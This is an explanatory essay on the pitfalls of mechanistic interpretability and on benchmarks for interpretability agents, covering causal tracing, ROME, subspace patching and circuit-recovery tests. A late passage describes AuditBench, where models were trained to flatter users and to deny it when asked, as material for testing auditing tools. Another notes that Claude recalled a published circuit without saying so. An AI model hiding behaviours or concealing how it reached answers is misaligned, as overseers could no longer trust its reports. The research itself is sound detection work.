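Reverse inference means concluding from activity in a region that a particular mental process took place. A researcher might see activity in Broca's area, which many studies link to language, and infer that a volunteer was silently using words. Poldrack (2006), in *Can Cognitive Processes Be Inferred from Neuroimaging Data?*, showed that the strength of this inference depends on how often the region is active without the process. If $A$ is activity in the region and $F$ is the process, Bayes' rule gives

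$$P(F \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(A \mid F)\,P(F) + P(A \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)}$$

Poldrack estimated from a database of published results that Broca's area was active in about 19% of comparisons involving language and 8.5% of other comparisons. If a task is equally likely to involve language or not, activity there raises the probability that it does from 50% to $0.19/(0.19 + 0.085) \approx 69\%$. If only one task in ten involved language, the probability would rise from 10% to about 20%.

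Labelled features invite the same mistake. Suppose a "deception" feature is active in 90% of a model's deceptive answers and 5% of its honest ones, and 1% of all answers are deceptive. When the feature is active, the chance that the answer is deceptive is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 15\%$$

An agent that examined only deceptive answers would know the 90% but not the 5%, and could not make this calculation.

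### Lesions in a machine that engineers understand

Damaging part of a system gives stronger evidence than just observing the system, because it shows what the behaviour depends on. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this and other neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

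"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, and by the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs would be called a "Donkey Kong transistor".

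The processor has no transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong. Its transistors carry out simple functions such as adding binary digits, and each game happens to use them differently. The lesion results correctly showed that Donkey Kong fails without certain transistors, but they gave the wrong idea of what those transistors do. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation.

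Lesioning larger parts gives a more sensible map of which part serves which function, but it still doesn't explain how the parts work. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* imagines a neuropsychologist who studies computers damaged by hammer blows and correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for the display, which doesn't explain how the card produces a picture.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports that removing certain transistors from a simulated chip stopped Donkey Kong from booting but not the other two games tested. It would be a mistake to call these "Donkey Kong transistors", because they likely carry out simple operations that aren't specific to any game. An agent can make the same mistake if it ablates an attention head, sees the model get worse at detecting repeated names, and labels it a "repeated-name head". To guard against this,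 the agent can test the ablation on unrelated tasks too. If the model also gets worse at closing brackets, for example, the label is probably too narrow.

### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

Interpretability researchers have tried to locate single facts inside language models. Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known method, causal tracing, in 2022. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

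1. Run the model normally and save its internal states. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved state for one token at a few neighbouring layers. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the tracing effect.

Meng and colleagues found the largest average effects in early and middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name. They used this result to choose a layer for ROME, which changes a fact by editing the weights of one MLP layer. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

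Hase and colleagues tested whether editing works best where the model stores a fact, using 652 facts learned by GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. If it does, ROME should succeed most at layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer choice explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

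These figures partly reflect ROME's average score of above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relationship between tracing and editing success was strongest when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy prompt, the task most similar to tracing itself.

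Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where the network carries information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change can override that information. Many layers may be able to store a given fact even if only some do. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. They studied short factual prompts in two models, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

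Tracing can also mislead about where a model stores a fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. These are only a few examples, and the results tended to fall in the same part of the model, but the variation is evidence against assigning the fact to a single layer. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that an important activation may contain the result of earlier computation. Restoring that activation can recover the answer "Seattle" even if the layer's weights do not store the fact.

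### Editing random places

Some researchers treat a successful edit as proof that a behavior is located where they made the edit. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this reasoning by studying truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They repeated an earlier study that had used probes to select the 16 heads whose activity best separated true from false answers. Adding a "truthful" direction to those heads made the model's answers more truthful. Applying the same procedure to 16 random heads often had no effect, and the difference was statistically significant ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$).

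The comparison with the control was unfair because the procedure used the same activations to choose the heads and to derive each head's direction, so heads with poor probe accuracy also got poor directions. An agent could reasonably stop at this comparison, since it has a causal effect and a control. Wang and Veitch instead trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The edits at random heads were then often as good as those at the selected heads, and both came close to fine-tuning the model without restricting the edit to particular heads.

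They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these edits worked about as well as the unrestricted fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy. The study covers one behaviour in one model, and the selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. Still, it shows that a control must be tuned as much as the candidate.

### What newer studies and benchmarks have changed

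Work from 2026 increasingly treats finding a mechanism and controlling it as separate problems. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied why language models put the wrong sign on mathematical answers. Several layers wrote the minus sign along a shared direction, so when only some of them were changed, the others compensated. A map of important layers did not reveal this compensation, or that in one model additional layers pushed in the opposite direction.

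*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning restricted to layers that causal tests had identified. The restricted version did clearly better in all three Qwen training runs but failed in other model families. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that localization did little to improve predictions of an intervention's effect. The best predictor was the effect of a weaker version of the same intervention, which suggests that an agent should test a weaker version before claiming control.

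Benchmarks have also made localization methods easier to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, score a circuit by replacing everything outside it with values from another prompt. If $m$ is the gap between the scores for the two possible answers, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{everything replaced})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything replaced})}$$

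A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's preference. MIB measures the average distance from 1 over many circuit sizes, so a method can't improve its score by choosing a convenient size. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, random circuits had a distance of 0.75, and circuits found by the best methods had a distance of 0.02 or 0.03. The final test used names that did not appear in the public data.

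MIB also includes a model trained to implement a known circuit. A method's score on this model is roughly the chance that it ranks a true connection above a false one. The best method scored 0.81 and random rankings scored 0.44. Patching each connection exactly scored 0.28, although it was among the best methods on GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have scored lower because it used fewer examples. They also note that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

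*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for methods that other teams submitted to MIB. One team repeatedly resampled the prompts and dropped connections whose effect kept switching between helpful and harmful. On the Mary and John task in Qwen-2.5, this gave a distance of 0.01, equal to the best earlier result. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, the distance was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 of an existing method. An agent therefore can't assume that a method that does well on one task will work on the next.

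### Ablation and components that compensate

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour by replacing the component's output and checking whether the behaviour survives. This can exaggerate the component's importance if the replacement value, such as zero, disrupts later layers.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a similar problem in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region soon recover. The sudden loss also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals. An ablated network has no time to relearn, so ablation results are closer to those of sudden silencing.

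Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. When researchers remove an attention head, later components sometimes compensate for part of its effect in the same run. This compensation, called self-repair, varies in size from prompt to prompt.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports that on the Mary and John task, GPT-2 Small's score for the right name is about 3.5 higher than for the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1. Suppose one head contributes 2.0 of this gap, but backup heads add 1.5 when it is missing. Ablating the head then lowers the gap by only 0.5, so an agent might dismiss it.

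The agent can estimate the compensation by ablating the head again while holding all later components at their original values. The gap now falls by the full 2.0, so later components compensated for 1.5 in the first ablation. That ablation showed that the network can work without the head, but this doesn't mean the intact network doesn't use it.

### Patching and sufficiency

Patching can test sufficiency, which is whether restoring a component's value is enough to bring a behaviour back. Causal tracing does this by restoring a saved state in a noisy run. The component is sufficient only if the rest of the network is still working, since no single head can produce an answer such as "Seattle" alone.

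Tests of necessity and sufficiency can disagree and both be correct. Redundant heads, like A and B in the two-pathway network, look sufficient but not necessary. If the network needs two heads together, ablating either one destroys the answer, but restoring only one does not help. An agent that runs only one kind of test will miss one of these arrangements. It may also need to test components in pairs.

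Patching with random noise can push the network into states that no ordinary text produces. MIB therefore takes replacement values from other real prompts, so each component receives a value it could have, although the combination of values may still be new.

The choice of the other prompt also determines what the patching test measures. Swapping the order of Mary and John tests what information the component carries about order, while replacing one of the names with a random one tests whether the model can distinguish the correct name from an unrelated one.

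### Interchange interventions and the stated operation

Interchange interventions, like the swaps in the Pythia experiments, test whether the network performs a stated operation. MIB uses the example of carrying the one in addition. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25, because the units add up to 12, and 0 in 30 + 47. The researcher takes the activations thought to represent the carry in the second sum and patches them into the first.

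If those activations hold only the carry, the model should output 32 instead of 42. If they hold the whole answer, it should output 77. If they have no role, it should still output 42. Each hypothesis predicts a different number, whereas an ordinary ablation might show only that the answer became wrong.

Researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such activations. DAS learns directions that, when swapped, change the model's answers as the hypothesis predicts. At the best layer in Llama-3.1, swapping the answer to an easy science question had the predicted effect 99% of the time. Swapping the carry did so 65% of the time, so the carry-the-one account describes that model only partly. Mueller and colleagues also found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating such variables.

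High accuracy is limited evidence, since even the untrained Pythia models reached it with flexible maps. MIB also leaves out every prompt that the model gets wrong, so its scores don't measure how the model makes mistakes.

### How a patch can open a dormant path

Even a simple linear direction can mislead. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along one direction can activate a path that the network does not normally use. To patch a direction $v$ of length 1 from run $A$ into run $B$, a researcher changes only the part of the activation $h$ that lies along $v$:

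$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

A network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three neurons illustrates the problem. The neurons have activations $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x$. Only the third neuron carries the signal, because the first varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

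Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along a direction that combines the first two neurons equally, changes the activations from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output to $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch does not change the third neuron, which carries the input to the output, yet it seems to have found where the network stores its input. The first neuron differs between the runs, and the patch uses that difference to activate the second.

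The same thing can happen in a language model. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 internal activations but writes only 768 numbers to later layers, so at least three-quarters of the possible directions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in an MLP layer and another in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to. Each direction appeared to encode whether the repeated name came first or second. They measured how much of the gap between the two names each patch closed, where more than 100% means the average preference reversed.

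| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "later components" means the three name mover heads that use this information. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in every version, as expected if it really carries the information. Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot reach the output eliminated most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the original answer.

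The researchers had already evaluated both directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, and this held-out test did not expose the problem. A null model was more revealing, because when they replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, they could find a direction with an even stronger effect.

This also helps explain why ROME works at so many layers. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, its edits were nearly equivalent to interventions along a single direction. Removing the part of that direction that cannot reach the output eliminated almost all of the effect. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant path, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

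### The defence of subspace patching

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that networks spread information across many neurons, and that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore. In their view, a patch that uses this variation reveals a fact about the network's geometry.

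They also apply the test to the toy network's third neuron, which does carry the signal. Keeping only the part of the neuron's direction that can affect the output leaves 20% of the effect, so the patched network outputs 1.8 instead of 5 and the test seems to reject a correct explanation. This result depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. When it is scaled back to length 1, the patched network outputs 5 for both the third neuron and the misleading direction. With or without rescaling, the toy network can't show that the test separates good directions from bad ones.

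Wu and colleagues' criticism of the measurements is stronger. The MLP patch closed 46.7% of the gap but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A patch that lowered the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would close about half the gap without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the partial effect still matters, because several components often contribute to one answer and three such effects together could reverse it.

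Wu and colleagues also object that the experiment on facts fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted this way may mean only "give the other answer".

The two groups disagree less about GPT-2 Small. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name position, patches in the residual stream changed the answer as predicted in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% for patches in the MLP layer. Neither group concludes that the MLP layer carries this information in normal use. Makelov and colleagues accept that two pathways could exist in the layer and cancel each other out, but they consider this unlikely, partly because random weights gave the same result. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a given position must pass through, and checking any direction with further experiments on the components that write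 and read it.

### What a convincing causal test needs

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) supports one localization claim with several checks. The paper examines how a model updates a stored state while working through operations from two mathematical groups. For one group, removing a single attention connection in layer 22 eliminated 94% of the effect being studied. Restoring the connection brought the effect back, removing matched control connections left it in place, and the result held on an independent set of prompts.

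For the other group, no single component accounted for more than 24%. The researchers fixed a route of four connections and tested it on ten sets of prompts, eight of them held out. Removing the route eliminated 68.7% of the effect, so they described the localization as partial.

An agent could plan a similar test for a head that supposedly signals whether the repeated name came first or second. It would first write down what each explanation predicts. If the head signals position, patching in its output from a sentence with the opposite order should push the model towards the wrong name, while patching from a sentence with the same order but different names should change little. If the head carries the repeated name itself, the patch with different names should also have a large effect.

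The agent then applies the same patches to control heads in the same layers. If it tuned the intervention for its chosen head, it has to put the same effort into tuning it for the controls, or it will repeat the unfair comparison that Wang and Veitch exposed. Because backup heads can hide an effect, the agent should also measure the result with later components held fixed.

The report should give both the effect as a share of the original gap, with its standard error, and the percentage of answers that changed. The dispute over the MLP direction shows why both numbers matter. A statement that the head "significantly affects" the answer could describe an effect of 2% or 90%.

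Finally, the agent has to say in advance which results would count against its claim. It might commit to giving up the position hypothesis if the opposite-order patch closes less than 20% of the gap, if control heads work equally well, or if the same-order patch has a similar effect. For example, *Human Interventions as Labels* recorded two predictions about how its findings would extend to other model families. Both were false, and the researchers did not fit a third because of a stopping rule they had set themselves.

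## Testing agents on problems with known answers

Researchers can't count an interpretability agent's errors on a new problem, because nobody knows the right answers. To learn how often the agent is wrong, they test it on circuits that people have already explained, or on systems built to contain a known mechanism.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham et al., 2023) tests agents on more than 2,000 small functions whose behavior is already known. One returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. The agent could only submit inputs and read the outputs. The best agent, running GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, often because it found the general pattern but missed an exception.

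Agents also searched too narrowly. They tended to start with words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds only to The New York Times. On functions that respond to a topic, GPT-4 succeeded 56% of the time on its own and 89% when Schwettmann and colleagues gave it ten starting words, two of them related to the topic. GPT-4 is now an old model. FIND also does not test causal claims, because the agents could not look inside the functions.

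### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six circuits that researchers had already found and explained. They gave the agent the components of each circuit, and it had to work out what each component did.

| Task | Model | Components | Published roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Mary and John | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
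| Acronyms (completing "CEO") | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects (naming an object's colour) | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking (naming the object in a box) | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, studied the components one at a time. The same model then grouped those that seemed to share a function. For comparison, Claude also explained each component in one shot, from precomputed results for ten prompts.

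GPT-5 judged each explanation by picking the closest match from the published descriptions for that circuit. An explanation counted as correct if the match was the published description of the component it explained. A separate score, which needed no judge, measured how much the system's groups of components overlapped with the published groups.

Both systems scored fairly well but rarely agreed completely with the experts. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system, so being able to design experiments did not consistently help.

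Agreement with the experts can also look better than it is. In the entity-tracking circuit, 40 of the 64 heads have the published role of "value fetcher", meaning they copy the name of the object in the box. A system that labeled every head a value fetcher would score 62.5% without running an experiment.

### Published labels that may be wrong

Some of the disagreements may come from errors in the published answers. Earlier work had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The head might still behave as described on some inputs, but the label is too simple.

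They also checked the 40 heads labeled as value fetchers on 500 prompts. Only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half of the cases, and one did so in just 2%. The other 28 labels may still be right, because a head can contribute without attending most strongly to the correct object. But an agent could lose marks for accurately describing what those 28 heads usually attend to.

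Published circuits can also be incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that circuits found by hand mostly preserve the model's correct answers but do poorly at reproducing its mistakes. An agent that recovered such a circuit perfectly would still leave the model's mistakes unexplained.

### The same score for different evidence

Scoring systems by matching their final explanations ignores how they reached them. When the agent studied a name mover head in GPT-2 Small, it tried sentences with other verbs, with three people, and with companies in place of people. It concluded that the head responds to human names and not to companies. The one-shot system could not run such tests, but both systems get the same credit if the judge matches their explanations to "name mover".

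The scoring can also miss unsupported claims. In the same report, the agent wrote that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", a claim none of its experiments had tested. A judge that only picks the closest published description cannot penalise this, nor can it reward the agent for finding a limit that the published description leaves out.

### Recall and informed guessing

The language model may be able to reproduce the known answer from memory, without doing the research. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 Small, without letting it run experiments or access the web. Claude listed all three name mover heads by layer and number, and all four heads that suppress attention to the repeated name, but put two extra heads in the group that detects repetition. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit from memory.

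This was not obvious from the agent's ordinary work. Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms. Its scores were imperfect even though it could recite most of the answer, so an imperfect score does not prove that an agent worked independently.

A model can also guess well without remembering the published answer. Claude said it did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but it proposed steps broadly like the published ones. It suggested that early heads link each object to its box, and later heads find the right box and copy the object's name. Anyone who knows how transformers usually work could propose something similar, so a good score on a familiar kind of task may reflect general knowledge more than evidence from the experiments.

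### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether the systems used their evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted it by degrees on the Mary and John task. They shuffled the numbers in each result, for example by assigning a head's attention weights to the wrong tokens, and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

$$\text{shown result} = (1 - \alpha) \times \text{real result} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled result}$$

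At $\alpha = 0$ each system received the real result, and at $\alpha = 1$ it received only the shuffled one. Both systems' scores changed little until $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, then dropped sharply. If Claude had recited the published roles and ignored the results, shuffling would have made little difference, so recall can't be the whole explanation.

The stable scores at lower noise are harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on "Mary". At $\alpha = 0.7$, "Mary" still receives at least 24%, while some random token receives about 56%. If the random token differs from prompt to prompt, only the correct name keeps recurring, so a careful reader could still find the pattern. A system that remembered the answer would also do well, so the test cannot distinguish recall from careful reading.

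The test also cannot rule out that Claude combines memory with evidence. Claude might remember the six published roles and use the attention patterns to decide which one fits each head. Shuffling would disrupt that strategy as much as it would disrupt a real investigation. On a new circuit, though, Claude would have no list of roles to choose from.

### Swapping heads to test a grouping

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. One set of weights in a head determines which tokens it attends to, and another determines what it copies from them. The researchers swapped each set separately and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities:

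$$\text{distance}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{\text{attend}}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{\text{copy}}}\right)$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The researchers averaged over 40 prompts per task and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. A head's silhouette is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is positive when the head is closer to its own group and negative when it is closer to another.

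| Task | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task but usually fell short of the experts. Individual runs varied widely. On the acronym task, the best run of each system scored 0.30, above the experts' 0.16. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the measure to choose among runs, but this would inflate the chosen run's score.

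Groupings that scored well on this measure tended to agree with the published ones, except in Pythia-160M, where the correlation was close to zero. The measure doesn't test whether the descriptions are right, so an agent that grouped the heads perfectly but gave every group the wrong label would score as well as one that labeled them all correctly.

### Circuits built to order

A researcher who plants a mechanism in a network knows the right answer without relying on an earlier study. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) starts with a short program, such as one that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "c, x, a", the outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. A compiler called Tracr then turns the program into a transformer whose parts all have known functions.

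Most weights in a compiled network are zero, unlike those in an ordinary network. Gupta and colleagues therefore train a new network to imitate the compiled one, both in normal use and under interchange interventions, where they swap the value of a matching component in both networks and train the new one to give the same output. They also penalise the new network if swapping a component outside the circuit changes its output. Without that penalty, outside components often ended up doing part of the computation.

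In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues built a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench from 84 of these networks. They traced each of the 163 components in the circuits back to the line of the program it implements. In the example, an MLP layer detects "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages that signal over the tokens so far. They left out the two Mary and John networks because an agent might remember the published answer.

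Their agent, HyVE (short for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain"), studies one component at a time:

1. It plans an observation, writes Python code to carry it out, and summarises what it sees.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about the component's role.
3. It plans a causal test, such as an ablation or a patch, writes and runs the code, and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. Its instructions are to reject the hypothesis if the result is ambiguous.
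4. If the test fails, it proposes another hypothesis, up to three in total. If none succeeds, it keeps the last one as a tentative answer.

After studying all the components, HyVE gives each one a short description and one of five labels, and states what task the whole network performs. An "indicator" detects a property of a token, a "mapper" transforms each token's value separately, a "combiner" merges several signals, an "aggregator" summarises many positions, and a "router" moves information between positions.

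| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because calling every MLP layer a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. The descriptions are a stricter test. Two language models scored each as wrong, partly right or correct, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score. These scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample.

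### Where HyVE went wrong

Khan and colleagues examined 17 components by hand to find out which step failed. They scored each hypothesis from 0 to 2 on how well it followed from the agent's own observations. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini each averaged 1.94, and Qwen averaged 1.41. A high score means the hypothesis was reasonable given the observations, not that it was true.

The plans for testing those hypotheses were weaker. On the same scale, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. The raters agreed much less about plans than about final descriptions, so small differences between the models' scores are unreliable. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran but often carried out an incomplete test. Common bugs included arrays of the wrong shape and token positions that were wrong because of the start-of-text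 marker.

The network that counts "x" shows how an incomplete test leads to a wrong explanation. An agent proposed that the attention head computes the running fraction, and planned to ablate the head and see whether the output changed. That test can show that the head is needed, but not how it works. The head attends equally to all the positions so far and averages the signal from the earlier layer, but one HyVE description wrongly included the claim that it attends mainly to positions containing "x". Patching in a different attention pattern could have distinguished between the two accounts.

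Causal testing improved the results, but in networks this small, a guess based on observation alone is often correct. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation step, Claude's label accuracy fell from 79% to 73%, and its accuracy in stating the task fell from 75% to 65%.

They also ran Claude Code with the same language model on 31 of the networks. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, about 77% of the time, but it performed a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the network, and in the other four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. A benchmark that scored only task identification would have rated the two agents equally.

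### A circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues then tested HyVE on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, as it added three numbers. The paper describing the circuit for this task came out after the stated training cutoffs of the three commercial models, so they were less likely to have memorized it. Since that paper did not give a role for every component, the researchers used their own interventions to work out reference roles for ten components.

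Some heads carried one of the three numbers to the end of the prompt. Four other components were deliberate traps. Their outputs seemed to point towards the right answer under the logit lens, but removing any one of them made almost no difference.

| Agent's model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

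The loop succeeded in Claude's work on one backup head. Claude first proposed that the head was a main route for the third number, but ablating it did not lower accuracy. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup and tested this idea by removing it along with two stronger heads. The reference experiments had also found that the head was a backup. With the two stronger heads removed, the model was right 41% of the time, and removing the backup head as well cut this to 12%.

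Gemini gave the best descriptions of the planted circuits but the worst of this one. It often mistook signals that only correlated with the answer for causes of it. A researcher who had chosen Gemini for its benchmark score would have chosen badly for this circuit. But this was a single circuit, and eight correct out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%.

### Whether planted results carry over

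*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warned that findings on Tracr networks might not generalise to naturally trained ones. The retrained networks in InterpBench have more realistic weights, and circuit-finding methods behave on them more as they do on ordinary networks. But the circuits in AgenticInterpBench average only about two components. Training also penalises any effect on the answer from outside the circuit, so agents get little practice with backup heads like those in Llama-3-8B.

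Faithfulness scores sometimes favour the circuit that does worse on held-out prompts. With replacement values taken from other prompts, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found this error in 8.7% of circuit pairs from planted networks and 18.0% of pairs from pretrained language models. The tasks and circuits also differed between the two sets, so planting may not account for the whole gap. Still, an agent that relies on faithfulness scores could make this mistake about twice as often on real models as its benchmark results on planted networks suggest.

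The way researchers plant a hidden behaviour also affects how easily an agent finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user, and to deny it when asked. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses. Averaged across its tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess.

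Tools that read the models' activations raised the success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built with one training method could create false confidence in a tool. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activations, have not clearly helped interpretability agents.

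Planted answers need checking too. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to make 30 more networks with the InterpBench procedure, but discarded 21 because they failed to reproduce their intended programs on new inputs. If it had kept those networks, an agent that described one correctly could have been marked wrong.

### Using a measured error rate

A benchmark score is most useful for judging a new claim when the new problem resembles the benchmark. Claude's 79% was measured on labels for components in small planted circuits, using HyVE's tools and one version of the model. If the model, the tools or the kind of claim changes, the score should be measured again.

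Errors also compound across a circuit. If an agent labels each component correctly 79% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it labels a ten-component circuit entirely correctly is $0.79^{10} \approx 9\%$. This figure matters more than the accuracy per component to someone relying on the whole explanation.

Overall accuracy also does not show how likely a hypothesis is to be true once it passes a test. By Bayes' rule, as with reverse inference, that probability depends on what share of the agent's hypotheses are true. Suppose an agent's tests support 90% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones. If half of its hypotheses are true, a supported one has an 82% chance of being true. If only one in five is true, as might happen in an unfamiliar part of a large model, the chance falls to 53%. A benchmark can measure the two support rates by recording the agent's verdict on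 every hypothesis it tests, including those it later drops. Readers can still only guess the share of true hypotheses on a new problem, so they should try several values.

The measurement also requires a fair number of test problems. With 163 components, an accuracy of 79% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, even if the components are treated as independent. That margin is too wide to rank Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 confidently by the accuracy of their labels.

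An evaluator could get a more relevant rate by mixing planted circuits into the agent's ordinary work without identifying them. The planted circuits should include backup components and misleading signals and be similar in size to the real ones. Otherwise the agent may recognise them or find them easier than problems with unknown answers.

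## Publication bias in agent-written research

An agent's measured error rate covers all the claims it makes, but readers usually see only the claims that someone chose to publish. Publication bias arises when researchers report positive results more often than negative ones, and it can mislead readers even if every published study is sound.

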